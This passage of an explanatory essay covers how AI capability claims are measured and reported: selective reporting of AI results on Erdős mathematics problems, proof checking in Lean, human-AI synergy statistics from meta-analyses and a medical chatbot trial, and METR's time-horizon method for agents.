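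Lanier is right that the test result alone can't separate the two explanations, but a better experiment can. Suppose that in 2015 judges mistook a program for a person in 10% of its conversations. A tester can mix those same conversations, unlabelled, with new ones and show them to judges today. If today's judges mistake the old program for a person 30% of the time, standards have fallen, since the conversations haven't changed. If the old program still fools 10% of the time and a new one fools them 50%, the new program is better at passing for a person. The tester can also include old and new conversations written by people, which would show whether people have started to write more like machines.

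This works because the judges don't know which conversation is which, and because the tester decided beforehand what would count as a pass. But a rule fixed in advance can still be a bad one. The credit-scoring program applied its rule consistently, and some people still adapted to it by borrowing only to raise their scores. The lender therefore has to check something the program doesn't control, such as whether those people repay any more reliably. Similarly, a school can test the children on paper, with the teaching program switched off.

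### Keeping the successes

Selective reporting can mislead even when every success is genuine and readers interpret each one correctly. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it described as a selection. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems and failed, but the company did not disclose how many. Readers therefore can't tell from the announcement whether the ten successes came from twelve attempts or two thousand.

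The mathematician Terence Tao has repeatedly complained about selective reporting of AI results, describing "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that a database of AI attempts at one large collection of problems showed success rates of 1 to 2% in January 2026, with most of the successes on easier problems.

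That collection consists of hundreds of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website and marks each as open or solved. A problem marked open may already have a published solution that Bloom and his contributors haven't found. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 had found ten solutions that people had already published. Finding published solutions is useful, but it is a different ability from solving open problems.

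### Seven hundred open problems

Two months later, a team led by Google DeepMind gave Aletheia, its mathematics agent, all 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to the answers at every stage, partly on Tao's advice.

Aletheia's checking component did the first filtering. It marked 212 answers as possibly correct, and nobody had time to grade the other 488. People did nearly everything after that. They set aside 12 answers that they couldn't call right or wrong, often because the question was too open-ended. Of the remaining 200, they found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, in many cases a trivial one. Of the other 13, nine already had a solution in the literature. Aletheia had found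 the published solution itself in five of those cases, and people found it in the other four. The last four answers were apparently new.

A reader could work out very different success rates from these figures, depending on which total the report gave:

| What remained | Number | Who did the filtering | The 13 as a share | The 4 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | People compiled the list | 1.9% | 0.6% |
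| Possibly correct answers | 212 | Aletheia | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Answers people could grade | 200 | People | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | People | 20.6% | 6.3% |
| Answers to the intended question | 13 | People | 100% | 30.8% |
| Apparently new answers | 4 | People, helped by Aletheia | – | 100% |

Dividing by 700 gives an estimate of how often Aletheia will solve an open problem. The 6.5% is the relevant rate for deciding whether to trust an answer that Aletheia has approved. The 100% at the bottom is what a reader would infer from an announcement that mentioned only the four new results.

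Even the number of new results depended on how thoroughly people searched the literature. It was nine before the final literature checks, which lowered it, and it fell again after the team showed the answers to outside experts and then to the public. Every reduction came from sorting out what people had already published, not from a mistake in the mathematics. *From Solvers to Research* gives five new and eight known solutions, which probably reflects an earlier count. With nine new results, the success rate over all 700 problems would have been 1.3%, more than twice the final figure.

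The four results are also quite modest. Two of them solve only part of a problem, and the team's experts judged that none would make a research paper on its own. Feng and colleagues think that problems like these stayed open because few people had looked at them. People had to sort through 212 answers to find the four, and they spent the most time working out what Erdős had meant and whether anyone had already solved the problem. Aletheia produced the mathematics in those four answers, but it could not have identified them among the 212.

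The figures may also be unfair to Aletheia. Some of the 488 ungraded answers may have been right. Most of the misread questions depended on technical terms with more than one accepted meaning, and nobody had given Aletheia the definitions on Bloom's site.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematicians can leave less of the grading to the person interpreting the output by using Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones and accepts or rejects the whole proof.

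Checking the proof in Lean would have settled one of the arguments in the sweep. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's answer to problem 1051, the most interesting of the four. At one important step, the answer cited "standard comparison theorems". Four graders thought this was good enough and the fifth thought it too vague. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the team published the answer from another run. Lean would have accepted the step only if it was proved, so the result would not have depended on how charitable the graders were.

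Lean checks the proof of whatever statement it is given, so a person still has to make sure that the statement is the right one. Problem 75 shows how hard this can be. Aletheia correctly solved the problem as the website stated it, and the website had copied it accurately from a paper by Erdős. But in that paper Erdős had mistakenly left out a condition on the size of the graph. Lean would have accepted a proof of the faulty version. Lean also can't determine whether a result is new or whether it matters.

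A reader may also wrongly assume that the Lean proof and the published paper contain the same argument. OpenAI supplied both for its Navier–Stokes solution. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared them in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that they differ. At one point the paper claims a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen still believes the Lean code contains a real solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the Lean proof is good evidence that the machine solved the problem, but it does not guarantee that the paper's argument is correct.

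*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) raises the possibility of a long, verified proof that nobody understands, not even the people who prompted the machine. They would know that the result was true but not why.

Insisting on Lean can also hide ability, because a machine might find a proof but run out of time while translating it. An OpenAI model's solution to an Erdős problem about distances between points took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean.

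### Sixty-eight problems and one attempt each

In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, released a benchmark designed to avoid most of these difficulties. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains that Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the Erdős problems still open that August, picking ones whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and no human help. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and a separate program checked that it had proved exactly the statement on file.

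People still did some interpreting, but before seeing any answers. Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures supplied 50 of the statements. An AI system translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that some of these may contain errors.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 very hard problems, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Astra's low score is more informative than a longer list of successes would be, because it also counts the 66 failures.

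Astra had solved a third problem during the official run. Erdős had worked since 1931 on sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection adds up to a different total. He conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>, and Astra disproved the conjecture. But OpenAI had not yet announced Astra's prices, so Epoch had metered its spending at an older model's lower rates. At the true prices the solution had cost $405, so Epoch left it out of the score, though it would have been easy to decide afterwards that such a famous problem deserved an exception.

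The model could not have picked up the answer from its questioners, as Clever Hans did, because nobody knew it. If it had followed Erdős's own expectation, it would have tried to prove the conjecture.

Epoch made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, and reported them separately. Over all its attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. It solved two of the five every time it tried them, six times out of six and four out of four, but solved two others only once in three tries. Including the failed attempts, the five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Someone who heard only that Astra had solved five would put its success rate at 7%, without knowing that it had several tries at most of the problems.

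By 29 October, people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released that month. The 25% combines every method and budget and counts solutions whether or not AI was involved, so it can't be compared with Astra's 3%. It does show that many of these problems were solvable just weeks after Bloom had picked them for their difficulty.

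OpenAI said how many problems it had tried for this release, which it had not done for its ten results in August. It tried about 4,000, and the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, or about 9% of that number. This is only a rough guide to how often the model succeeds. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so it may have left out correct ones it thought minor. Some of the published results were also wrong. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

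Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Other people could then see whether those problems were harder than the ones it solved or whether the model just had less luck with them. Some mathematicians also suspect that the model came up with some of the questions itself, because they doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have. That would be an interesting ability, but a system that picks its own questions may pick ones it can answer.

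### Four controls to ask for

An assessor can apply the lessons of these cases without help from mathematicians. Suppose a housing association wants to know whether a chatbot can answer its tenants' letters. The manager has seen a few excellent replies, but the supplier chose them.

She should begin by choosing 100 old letters at random and writing down what a correct reply to each must contain before giving any of them to the chatbot. She should also give the chatbot the rules her staff work from, so that it doesn't fail because it lacks a definition, as Aletheia sometimes did. If a letter is too ambiguous to grade, she should report it separately rather than drop it.

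She should then keep the output exactly as it arrived. Editors fix errors without thinking of it as help. When Feng and colleagues prepared another DeepMind model's solution to a stronger version of problem 75, they found an invalid step and fixed it by adding an assumption. They also noted an invented reference. Because they disclosed the changes, readers know that the original proof didn't work. A clerk who corrects the rent figure in a chatbot's letter before passing it on probably won't mention the correction.

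The grading should be blind. The manager gives a colleague the chatbot's replies mixed with replies from staff, all in the same typeface, along with a few that contain deliberate mistakes. If he misses those mistakes, he is reading too generously. First Proof's reviewers also work from anonymized solutions, but removing a name may not be enough when the style is recognizable. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that some of OpenAI's manuscripts were AI rubbish, and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. A reader like that could miss a correct proof. The manager can ask her colleague to guess who wrote each reply, and if he is usually right, the grading wasn't really blind.

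Finally, she should count every attempt, including crashes, repeats and whatever the supplier tried before the official test. If the supplier wrote five versions of the chatbot's instructions and kept the one that did best on her 100 letters, its score is probably too high, because the best of five is likely to have been partly lucky with those particular letters. She should run that version once more on letters nobody has used yet and report that result.

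## Compare the person alone, the machine alone and the two together

Even after grading the chatbot's letters fairly, the housing manager doesn't know whether to give the chatbot to her staff. Suppose her clerks answer 85% of letters correctly and the chatbot answers 90%. With its help, the clerks might reach 95% because they catch its mistakes, or only 88% because they overrule it when it's right. She can't work out their combined accuracy from the separate scores, so she has to measure it.

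To do this, she divides a pile of old letters at random into three. Clerks answer one part alone, the chatbot answers another alone, and clerks answer the last part with the chatbot. A colleague grades everything blind, by the same rules. If *H* is the human score, *M* the machine's and *P* the pair's, she can make two comparisons:

augmentation = *P* − *H*

synergy = *P* − max(*H*, *M*)

Here max(*H*, *M*) is the larger of the two. If the pair scores 88%, augmentation is 3 points and synergy is −2 points. The clerks have improved, but tenants would have received more correct letters from the chatbot alone.

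*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) explains when each measure is useful. Where law or safety rules out leaving a job to the machine, augmentation is the relevant measure. Elsewhere people usually hope for synergy, because without it they could use the person or the machine, whichever does better alone.

### Spotting fake hotel reviews

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, asked people recruited online to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes by writers who had never stayed at the hotel. There were 800 of each, so guessing would be right about half the time. One group worked alone, and another saw an AI's verdict on each review. A third group saw the verdicts and also a warning on the types of review the AI handled badly, which were those with fewer than 50 words and those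 with more than three exclamation marks.

No AI was running. The researchers scripted the verdicts so that exactly 22 of every 30 were right, or 73%, but told people that the AI was 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues give the results as 55% for people alone, 73% for the AI alone and 69% for the pair. The 69% seems to come from the group that saw the warnings. Augmentation is therefore 69 − 55 = 14 points, and synergy is 69 − 73 = −4 points.

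The pairs could have done much better. Of each person's 30 reviews, 20 were ordinary, and the AI got 19 of those right. It got two of five right in one difficult group and one of five in the other, and the warnings stated these accuracy rates. Since every review is either genuine or fake, someone could have accepted the AI's verdicts on the ordinary reviews and reversed the rest. Without reading any reviews, that person would have scored 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 out of 30, or 87%.

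People did not do this. Cabrera and colleagues found that the warnings mainly led people to rely more on the AI for the ordinary reviews. When they learned that a verdict was probably wrong, they apparently didn't know whether to override it. So the 69% depended on how people used the machine as well as how good its verdicts were.

### Why the credit does not divide neatly

How much of the 69% belongs to each party? We can start from the 50% that anyone would get by guessing. People working alone add 5 points to that, and the AI alone adds 23. If these gains simply added up, the pair would reach 78%. The *interaction term* is the gap between the pair's real score and this sum. With *c* for the score that chance alone would give:

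interaction = *P* − *H* − *M* + *c* = 69 − 55 − 73 + 50 = −9

Because the interaction isn't zero, each party's share depends on the order in which we count them. If we start with guessing and add the person first, the score rises by 5 points, and adding the AI raises it by another 14. If we add the AI first, the score rises by 23 points, and adding the person lowers it by 4. Both orders add up to 19 points above chance, and nothing in the experiment favors either one.

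In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share out what a group has gained, which is to average each member's contribution over every possible order. For two parties this gives:

person's share = ½[(*H* − *c*) + (*P* − *M*)] = ½(5 − 4) = 0.5 points

machine's share = ½[(*M* − *c*) + (*P* − *H*)] = ½(23 + 14) = 18.5 points

Shapley proved that only his method meets a short list of reasonable conditions, including that the shares add up to the total. But with two parties, his method divides the 9-point shortfall equally between them. Someone who thinks the people were at fault for ignoring good advice could fairly attribute all of it to them.

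The Shapley split, which credits the person with half a point, is also of little use for most decisions. If a travel website already uses the AI, paying people to check its verdicts would probably lower the score by 4 points. If the website already employs people to check reviews, adding the AI would raise their score by 14.

*A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems* (Campero and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which fifty people who couldn't program used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, to write the code for web pages. They did about as well as human programmers. Neither they nor GPT-3 could have done the task alone, so the result depended entirely on the interaction between them. If we score each party alone as 0 and the pair as 1, whichever party we add second gets all the credit. Shapley's method averages over both orders, so it gives each party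 half.

The interaction term can also mislead near the top of a scale. Cabrera and colleagues ran a second task in which people identified birds of ten species from photographs. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the pair 90%, so synergy was 9 points. Yet with chance at about 10%, the interaction is 90 − 81 − 73 + 10 = −54, because adding both separate gains to chance would give an impossible 144%. Both the people and the AI could name many of the birds alone, and the pair's score counts those birds only once.

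Simpler ways to divide the credit are worse. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, divide the machine's solo score by the pair's score to measure how much the pair depends on the machine. For the birds this gives 73 ÷ 90, or 81%. Di Santi and Florida warn against reading this ratio as a strict share of the work. The same division would give the person 90%, and the two figures add up to 171%.

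### Putting different experiments on one scale

One experiment may count correct answers and another the minutes a task took. To combine them, Vaccaro and colleagues use *Hedges' g*, which expresses a difference between two averages as a multiple of the standard deviation of individual scores:

*g* = *J* × (average of the pairs − average of the baseline) ÷ *s*

The baseline for augmentation is the people alone, and for synergy it is the people or the AI alone, whichever does better. The standard deviation, *s*, is pooled across the groups being compared. *J* corrects for small groups and is roughly 1 − 3/(4*N* − 9), where *N* is the total number of people. Suppose 25 people judge hotel reviews alone and 25 others judge them with the AI, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. The 14-point augmentation is 14 ÷ 12 = 1.17 standard deviations. *J* is 0.98, so *g* is 1.15.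 By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

A drawback of this measure is that it depends on how much people vary in ability. If the people had been twice as varied, *g* would be half as large, even though the AI would still have raised the average score by 14 points.

Campero and colleagues preferred a ratio that anyone can read without knowing statistics:

ratio = *P* ÷ max(*H*, *M*)

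For the hotel reviews this is 69 ÷ 73 = 0.95, and for the birds it is 90 ÷ 81 = 1.11, an 11% improvement. But a ratio makes sense only if zero means none of the thing being measured. The supplement to a later version of the paper, *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, gives the example of temperature, since 100°F is not twice as hot as 50°F. Test scores have a similar problem when people can guess. If we count only the points above the 50 expected from guessing, the ratio for the hotel reviews falls to 19 ÷ 23 = 0.83.

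The ratio also understates improvements near 100%. With the AI's help, people's mistakes about birds fell by nearly half, from 19 in a hundred to 10. The supplement allows for this by converting percentages to odds. A score of 90% is 9 right answers for each wrong one, a score of 81% is about 4.3, and the ratio of these odds is 2.1.

Campero and colleagues calculated the plain ratio for 79 results from 25 papers published in 2021. The average was about 1, which means no improvement over the better party alone. The highest was 1.36, for a question-answering task in which people scored 57%, the machine 50% and the pair 78%. The lowest was 0.44, where people scored 17%, the machine 75% and the pair 33%. The researchers also surveyed specialists who had run such experiments, and 49 replied. Their median guess, that pairs had improved on the better party by 20% on average, was too high.

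### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues then carried out a much larger analysis. They searched 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 74 with measurements of people alone, AI alone and the two together. These papers covered 106 experiments and 370 separate effects.

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
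| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in tasks of creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the pair usually did worse than the stronger party alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means that about 74% of pairs did better than the average person alone, and a *g* of −0.23 means that about 41% of pairs did better than the stronger party's average alone.

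Whether the person or the AI was better alone made a big difference to how well they did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at noticing when it is wrong. That would explain why the same kind of advice helped people with birds, which they knew well, but left them scoring lower than the AI alone on hotel reviews. This is only a hypothesis, because nobody randomly assigned people to be good or bad at a task.

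The averages need some caution. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments were more likely to be published if people improved with AI, so the 0.64 may be too high. The −0.23 may slightly overstate the pair's loss, because the better of two measured scores is more likely to have been raised by luck. Individual results varied enormously. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither the person nor the machine can do alone, such as the non-programmers' web pages, where the pair gains most.

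An average score can also hide the reason for keeping a person involved. Suppose a chatbot working alone makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 letters, and one of them wrongly tells a family that they must leave their home. A clerk who checks the letters catches that mistake but introduces 30 small ones. Synergy is negative, but the manager would be right to keep her. A referee made this objection to an early version of the analysis in 2023, arguing in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* that people supervise machines mainly to guard against rare, serious errors. Vaccaro and colleagues now recommend weighting mistakes by how serious they are.

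In one experiment, 100 programmers wrote web pages 27% faster with GPT-3, but the same referee suspected that this gain was already out of date. GPT-3's successor, GPT-4, could by then write code faster and better than many people, and a person who checks such a model's code slows it down. The researchers dropped the experiment from the published paper.

### What happened to human-with-engine chess

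If AI keeps improving, it will outperform people at more and more tasks, and the pattern in the table suggests that synergy will become rarer as it does. Chess went through this change earlier than most activities.

In 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in Spain in which both players could consult a computer. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier without computers. The machines had cancelled out much of his advantage in calculation. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov credited their skill in directing the computers. He added that Hydra, a chess supercomputer, had been no match for a strong player with a laptop. So for a time, a person and a computer together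 could play better chess than either could alone.

Engines then became so strong that a player who overrules one usually chooses a worse move. Suppose a player and an engine together once won 60% of the available points against a field of opponents, while the engine alone won 50%. The player was adding 10 percentage points. If a better engine wins 75% both alone and with her, she adds nothing, even though she plays as well as she ever did, because the engine now finds the moves she used to find for it.

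It is harder to tell whether people have stopped contributing completely. In correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move and use engines freely, the best players now draw nearly all their games. This may be because people add nothing, or because both sides play so well that a small human contribution no longer changes the result. A tester could find out by matching an engine against a person with the same engine, giving both sides the same computing time, and starting from positions unbalanced enough to produce some wins.

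### People with practice and newer machines

Most of the 106 experiments tested people who were new to the machine. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that a typical participant had one session, about 30 tasks and no practice. Only 10 of the papers included experiments in which people found out after each task whether they had been right, and without that feedback a person can't easily learn when to trust the machine.

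Berger and colleagues estimated synergy at −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers; *g* was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. A convincing explanation may do harm if people never find out that it was wrong. But the experiments with feedback also differed in other ways from those without it. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and Berger and colleagues call for ones that do.

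People may also get worse at a task by leaving it to a machine, which would distort the comparison. Suppose that after six months with the AI, the hotel reviewers' score without it falls from 55% to 52%, while the pair still scores 69%. Augmentation has then risen from 14 points to 17 only because the people lost some of their skill. Di Santi and Florida therefore recommend testing people without the AI at regular intervals. They support their proposal only with a computer simulation, which doesn't show how often people lose skill this way.

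Few trials with models from 2025 or later compare all three conditions. The best-known trial from 2025, METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, compared only people working alone and people working with AI. METR had 16 programmers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to measure augmentation instead of asking people about it. The trial did not include AI working alone, so it could not measure synergy.

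Models have improved a great deal since then, and programmers have got used to them. As people come to depend on a machine, it becomes harder to find out what they would do without it. In February 2026, METR reported that when it tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR thought AI was probably saving them time by then, but couldn't give a reliable estimate.

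### Patients and chatbots

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues that tested whether chatbots help the public make medical decisions. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), nearly 1,300 people read a description of a patient, written by doctors, and had to say what might be wrong and what the patient should do. One patient was a young man who developed a severe headache after a night out. Some people used a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

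According to Newsmax's *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), a Reuters report, three models from OpenAI, Meta and Cohere identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3% when tested without the participants. People who used the models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. So there was no augmentation, and the pairs scored at least 60 percentage points below the models alone at identifying conditions and at least 12 points below them at deciding what to do.

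The researchers studied about 30 of the conversations closely. People often left out important details or got them wrong, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Two people described the same symptoms of bleeding on the brain, including a stiff neck. One called it the "worst headache ever" and the chatbot correctly sent them to hospital. The other called it "terrible" and the chatbot advised lying down in a dark room. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, about half of the mistakes appeared to come from the users.

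We can't blame the users for the whole gap between the two scores. When the models worked "alone", they received the doctors' full written description, in which somebody with medical training had already chosen the details and put them in order. Users passed on only what seemed worth typing. The 94.9% therefore includes some help from doctors.

The trial also showed that the models were weak at asking patients for important details. A doctor who hears about a terrible headache will ask how suddenly it started, because patients don't know which details matter. A chatbot that waits for patients to mention those details can fail to help them even if it passes a written exam. Asking good questions takes intelligence, and a tester can measure this skill separately. The tester writes out everything a patient knows, reveals each fact only when the model asks about it, and counts how many of the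 important facts the model finds.

The results may not hold for current chatbots. CNA notes that OpenAI has since retired the model that people used in the trial, and that the company says, based on its own data, that its newer models are significantly better at answering health questions. People may also take more care over their own symptoms than over those of an imaginary patient. A new trial with real users would be needed to check, since the models' high scores when tested alone did little to predict the results when people used them.

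### Skill at working with a machine

Two people who know equally little about medicine may get very different answers from the same chatbot. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025), Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann tried to measure how well people work with AI separately from how well they work alone, using data from 667 people who had answered questions both ways.

They used *item response theory*, a method that exam boards use to estimate the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In its simplest form:

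log-odds of a correct answer = person's ability − question's difficulty

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so they are zero when a right answer and a wrong one are equally likely. Someone with an ability of 1 has about a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 50% chance if the difficulty is 1. The method therefore doesn't penalize people who happen to get hard questions.

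Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability to work alone and ability to work with AI, and found that the two were distinct. People who were good at seeing things from another person's point of view did better with the AI, but no better alone. This makes sense if part of the skill is working out what information the machine lacks and supplying it, such as how suddenly a headache began.

Anyone judging the machine should hold this skill constant. If one company tests its model with people who are good at working with AI and a rival tests its own with beginners, the difference between the pairs may come entirely from the people. The Claude Code sessions suggested that knowledge of the subject matters too, so a tester should record both.

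### Whether to test AI with people as a matter of course

Some researchers want developers to test every important model with people. In 2025 Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson proposed "centaur evaluations", named after the chess term for a person playing with an engine. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that developers build whatever scores well on benchmarks, and that testing AI alone favours machines that replace people. Testing people and machines together would encourage developers to make machines that ask questions, admit uncertainty and help people learn.

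This is mainly an argument about what kind of AI would be good for society. Someone who rejects it may still want such tests, because a score for the machine alone can be a bad guide to what people will achieve with it, as it was in the medical trial. Kulveit and colleagues also cite research that found the most accurate AI is not always the best partner. People can learn to catch the mistakes of a slightly less accurate machine if those mistakes are predictable. Kulveit and colleagues add that developers already test people and models together when they want to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

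They suggest starting with programming. Participants would fix real bugs from public software projects, and testers would compare people alone, AI alone, people working alongside the AI, and people who hand over a task and come back to it later. The testers would measure the quality of the work, the time it took, and how often people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. They would also test everyone without AI before and after.

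One objection to this comparison is that testing people is slow and expensive. A developer can run an AI through thousands of questions overnight, but has to recruit people, pay them and wait for them. People also differ from one another, which makes small differences between AIs hard to detect. Suppose people average 69% with one AI and 73% with another, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. By the usual statistical standards, a tester would need about 140 people with each AI to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the difference were 14 points, 12 people with each would be enough.

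Kulveit and colleagues accept that such tests are slower and more expensive, so they would keep tests of the machine alone for quick screening. Developers could then try out designs on simulated users and save real people for systems close to release. The simulated users are the weak part of this plan because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, they probably show less bias, tiredness and variety than real ones. For example, a simulated patient who always mentions the stiff neck would make a chatbot look safer than it is.

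Testers can reduce the cost by having each person use both machines, in random order and on different tasks, so that differences in skill between people largely cancel out. This works less well if what people learn from one machine changes how they use the next. However many people take part, it still matters who they are. Students paid to judge a chatbot's medical advice can't show how well it would serve a frightened 80-year-old, so testers have to recruit people similar to the intended users and report who took part.

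## Measure how far the machine gets without help

When the housing manager gave a third of her letters to the chatbot alone, no clerk changed its replies. But she had chosen the letters, supplied the rules and decided what a correct reply must contain. A test of a machine "alone" therefore still depends on the people who prepared it, even though no operator helps while the machine works.

### What people still do in a test without people

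METR, which ran the trial of programmers working with and without AI, also runs the best-known tests of how far agents get by themselves. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR runs them. Staff first try a model on a small practice set of tasks, choose a harness that suits it, and fix faults unrelated to its ability. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, limiting the time and the amount of text the model may process. Afterwards, people and language models look for signs of cheating, and several reviewers check each suspicious run before settling its score. The whole process usually takes at least a week or two, although the runs themselves should take about a day.

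None of this gives the agent a solution, but people have already done some of the work that an employee would have to do herself. They wrote each task with clear instructions, everything needed to solve it, and a result that a program can check. At work, finding out what the boss wants can be a large part of the job. The score therefore measures how well a model does in a particular harness, on tasks that people have already made clear. Anyone reporting the score has to name the harness too, because changing only the harness moved Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by tens of points.

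### How METR arrives at a time horizon

Knowing that an agent solved 60 tasks out of 100 doesn't help much unless we know how hard they were. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring difficulty by how long a task takes skilled people. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR finds it in four steps:

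1. **Time people on the tasks.** METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, multiplying the times gives 8, and the cube root of 8 is 2 hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates or times from its own checks.
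2. **Run the agent** on the same tasks and record how often it succeeds.
3. **Fit a curve** that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. **Read off the point** where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the *h* and *b* that best match the agent's record. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. Suppose *h* is 4 hours and *b* is 1. The agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the fit uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two is the same step as going from eight to sixteen.

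A four-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people. People often misread it as the time an agent can work alone, but agents that succeed typically finish several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up.

An agent also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. METR looked at the results of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which third a task belonged to could predict the result much better than someone who knew only the horizon.

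A company that wants to leave an agent unattended would rather know its 99% horizon. METR doesn't report one because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### How far to trust the values

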